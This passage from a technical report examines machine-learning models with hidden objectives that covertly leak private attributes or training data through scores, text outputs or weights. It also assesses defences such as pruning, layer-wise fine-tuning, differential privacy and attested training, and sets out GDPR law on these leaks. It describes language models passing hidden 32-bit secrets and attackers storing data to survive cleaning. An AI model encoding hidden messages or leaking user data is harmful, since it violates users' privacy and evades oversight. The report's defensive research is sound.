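The tolerance removed most of the leak. A guess about gender that is right 65% of the time conveys about 0.07 bits, compared with 0.8 bits for one that is right 97% of the time. The result for the doll may overstate the protection, because the model may have had trouble noticing one purchase in a long list.

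Unlike the limit on the advertising labels, these figures come from one attack and don't limit what a better one could leak. A tolerance of 5 points in either direction allows up to 11 whole-number scores, or about 3.5 bits, which is more than enough to encode a yes-or-no fact. The fine-tuning did not exploit that capacity well. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a lower bound on the leak, not as strong evidence of privacy. They also warn that leaks add up when many credentials are based on the same records.

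They expect more expressive credentials to leak more. A score has few acceptable values, so the model has to change its behaviour noticeably to convey even one bit. A paragraph of text has many acceptable wordings at every step, so small changes can convey much more, which is how the language models passed on 32-bit secrets. A written justification would make it easier to spot shoppers who manipulate their purchase history to get a better score, but it would also let a model with a hidden objective leak more.

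A coarser score, from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, leaves less room to encode private data. The most reliable measure is to remove irrelevant fields from the records before they reach the model, because it can't leak data it never receives. In the experiment, gender was listed at the start of the input and would have been easy to delete, although a model might still infer it from the purchases. A photograph has no gender field to delete, and the face that a smile detector needs also shows the person's gender.

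### Changing the model before using or exporting it

A user who has the weights can also try to disrupt the hidden objective without reducing accuracy on the claimed task. One way is pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. If the hidden objective relies on spare capacity, pruning might remove the leak.

Malekzadeh and colleagues tested pruning on classifiers that sorted faces into three age bands and leaked race. When they removed up to half the weights, honesty hardly changed and curiosity stayed high, although in some versions curiosity fell faster than honesty. When they removed more, both fell sharply. No amount of pruning reliably removed the leak while keeping the classifier useful. They also note that a provider could prepare a classifier to withstand pruning better.

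A data holder who worries that training data is stored in the weights can replace the last digits of every weight with random ones. This destroys whatever was stored in those digits, and it need not reduce accuracy, because classifiers usually don't need such precise weights. But it is unlikely to remove data that the network has learned to reproduce, or to stop a smile detector from leaking gender if it has learned to do so, because small changes to the weights leave learned behaviour mostly intact.

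Further training changes the weights more thoroughly. *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning* (Thellier, Li et al., 2025) proposes that hospitals fine-tune every model on its claimed task before it leaves a data lake. The method makes large changes to the first layers, which the known attacks depend on, and changes the last layers 100 times more slowly to preserve performance on the claimed task.

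They tested it on classifiers that had stored medical images with the Transpose method, which runs a network in reverse. The next table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the claimed task and the structural similarity (SSIM) between the recovered images and the originals.

| Images | AUC before | AUC after | SSIM before | SSIM after ordinary fine-tuning | SSIM after the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
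| Skin lesions, 28 × 28 pixels | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Chest X-rays, 224 × 224 pixels | 0.679 | 0.743 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Chest X-rays, 512 × 512 pixels | 0.497 | 0.662 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |

Ordinary fine-tuning left much of the images intact, while the new method made them unrecognisable and took 27% longer. The AUC rose for both sets of X-rays because storing the images had interfered with learning the claimed task. But accuracy fell from 72.7% to 70.5% for skin lesions and from 64.6% to 55.3% for the larger X-rays. Before the treatment, the larger X-ray model's AUC was no better than guessing, so a hospital that tested it would have had little reason to export it.

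Thellier and colleagues also checked whether a thief could train a new classifier on the recovered images. For skin lesions, the new classifier's AUC was 0.817 without the defence and 0.511 with it, which is close to guessing. For X-rays, the AUCs were 0.560 and 0.508, so the recovered images were of little use even without the defence.

The defence worked less well on models that carried compressed images in their weights. Every kind of fine-tuning tested destroyed those images, because this way of storing them is fragile. But on the larger X-rays, the defence failed to restore the model's performance on the claimed task, probably because that network's design is more sensitive to changes in its early layers. The paper therefore recommends monitoring performance while applying the defence.

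An attacker who expects this defence can store the data in a sturdier way. Early tests by the same researchers suggested this would work, and the images stored by their 2026 method partly survived cleaning.

Fine-tuning may also help against leaks through a model's answers. Breckenridge and colleagues cite research in which hidden messages in language models' outputs tended to disappear after further training on harmless data. Neither study tested this on an image classifier that leaks through its scores. Fine-tuning would need labels from a trusted source, since the student networks trained on a leaking teacher's scores also leaked.

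### Differential privacy and verified training

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single record has much influence on a result. In machine learning, the result is usually the trained model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record, such as one patient's scan. For every set S of possible models, the guarantee requires

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

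Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a result that has a 1% chance without the patient's scan has at most a 2.7% chance with it. The usual method limits how much each example can change the weights in one training step and then adds random noise to the change. A model trained this way with a small ε is unlikely to hold a recognisable copy of one patient's scan, because such a copy would be very unlikely to appear if the scan were missing. The noise also makes the model less accurate.

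This protects people in the training data, but not someone who later gives the model a photograph. That photograph is in neither D nor D′, and the inequality constrains only the outcome of training, not what the trained model does with a new input. A provider could train a smile detector with differential privacy on volunteers' faces and still make it leak each user's gender. Malekzadeh and colleagues also distinguish attacks on training data from attacks on one user at inference.

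To protect the user, the noise has to be in the output, as it is in the advertising design. There, changing the true label changes the probability of any particular output by a factor of at most e³, or about 20. Over all four labels together, ε is about 12, which Tiwari and colleagues call weak formal privacy. They rely more on the coarse labels and the limit in bits.

Differential privacy also fails if the training program doesn't add the required noise. A company has a motive to leave the noise out, because the model is more accurate without it. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one component of Apple's differential privacy system ran with the protection switched off. The paper proposes having secure hardware check the training and issue a certificate.

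Secure hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it runs. But training a language model entirely in a secure processor takes 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as training it on ordinary graphics chips. In the design by Ge and colleagues, the graphics chips do the heavy calculations, while the secure processor generates the noise, keeps the official copy of the model and recalculates randomly chosen steps to catch cheating. The design added only 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time for language models. A purely cryptographic proof can make training more than 1,000 times slower, even for a small model.

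Random checks are very likely to catch frequent cheating but can miss rare cheating. In the attacks that Ge and colleagues tried, fewer than 50 dishonest steps (less than 1% of the training) improved the model's accuracy little or not at all and caused no measurable extra leakage. They don't claim that this holds for every attack. The company in their experiments cheated to get a more accurate model, whereas someone with a hidden objective would use the dishonest steps for a different purpose.

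The certificate shows that training followed the declared privacy procedure. It would directly address a hidden objective only if it also showed which loss and data the program used, and if someone had read the program and found no second term in the loss. Checking the loss alone isn't enough, because the student networks learned to leak data with an ordinary loss.

Providers may not want to show their training code to anyone. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that a language model in secure hardware could review the code and issue a signed report without revealing it. Their prototype found a password-like key and a common security flaw in a toy web server. They didn't test the harder task of finding a hidden term in a loss function. They also acknowledge that the code's author might fool the reviewer or that the report might reveal parts of the code.

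All these certificates depend on the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack it. Breckenridge and colleagues list attacks that read protected data, others that forge attestations, and a physical attack that extracts the signing key, which lets the attacker certify anything.

### What European law requires

A provider that reads a private attribute out of a smile score probably also breaks the law in the European Union. Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. A smile score linked to a user's account is personal data, and a provider that secretly decodes it is using it for a purpose it never stated. Malekzadeh and Gündüz note that profiling usually counts as legitimate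 if users know what data a company collects and explicitly agree, but the user of the smile detector agreed to share a smile score, not her ethnicity.

The same article requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose. A regulator could therefore ask why an age check needs raw scores when a yes or no would do.

Running the model on the user's own device doesn't avoid these rules. Tiwari and colleagues cite guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators. Under the guidelines, the consent rule for information on a user's device also covers information produced there, once a third party receives it or anything derived from it. This means that even a randomised label needs consent if a third party receives it.

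Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A smile detector that leaks ethnicity therefore falls under this prohibition. Gender and age are not on the list, so a detector that leaks either is subject only to the GDPR's general rules.

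The Court of Justice of the European Union has applied Article 9 to information that a company or authority could infer. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials (C-184/20), it held that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal that person's sexual orientation and so counts as processing sensitive data. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), it held that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company meant to obtain it. In a 2024 case about medicines ordered online (C-21/23), it treated the orders as health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

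The reasoning in these cases applies well to a message hidden in a model's output, although none of them involved one. A decoder that infers ethnicity from a smile score is sometimes wrong, but under the 2023 judgment this would not be a defence. The broad reading also creates a problem for honest providers, since ordinary scores can reveal a little about ethnicity too. For example, a decoder could guess race from a normal age classifier's output somewhat better than chance. These judgments don't set a minimum accuracy below which an inference stops being sensitive.

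In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which Tiwari and colleagues cite, the court held that calculating a probability can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. An insurer that based its decisions on a hidden estimate of a customer's health could therefore also come under the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions.

A regulator needs evidence of the second use to enforce any of these rules. The user's phone sends only the score that the user agreed to share, and the decoder runs on the provider's computers. The regulator would have to find the decoder or its results on those computers, or test the model and show that its scores reveal more than they should.
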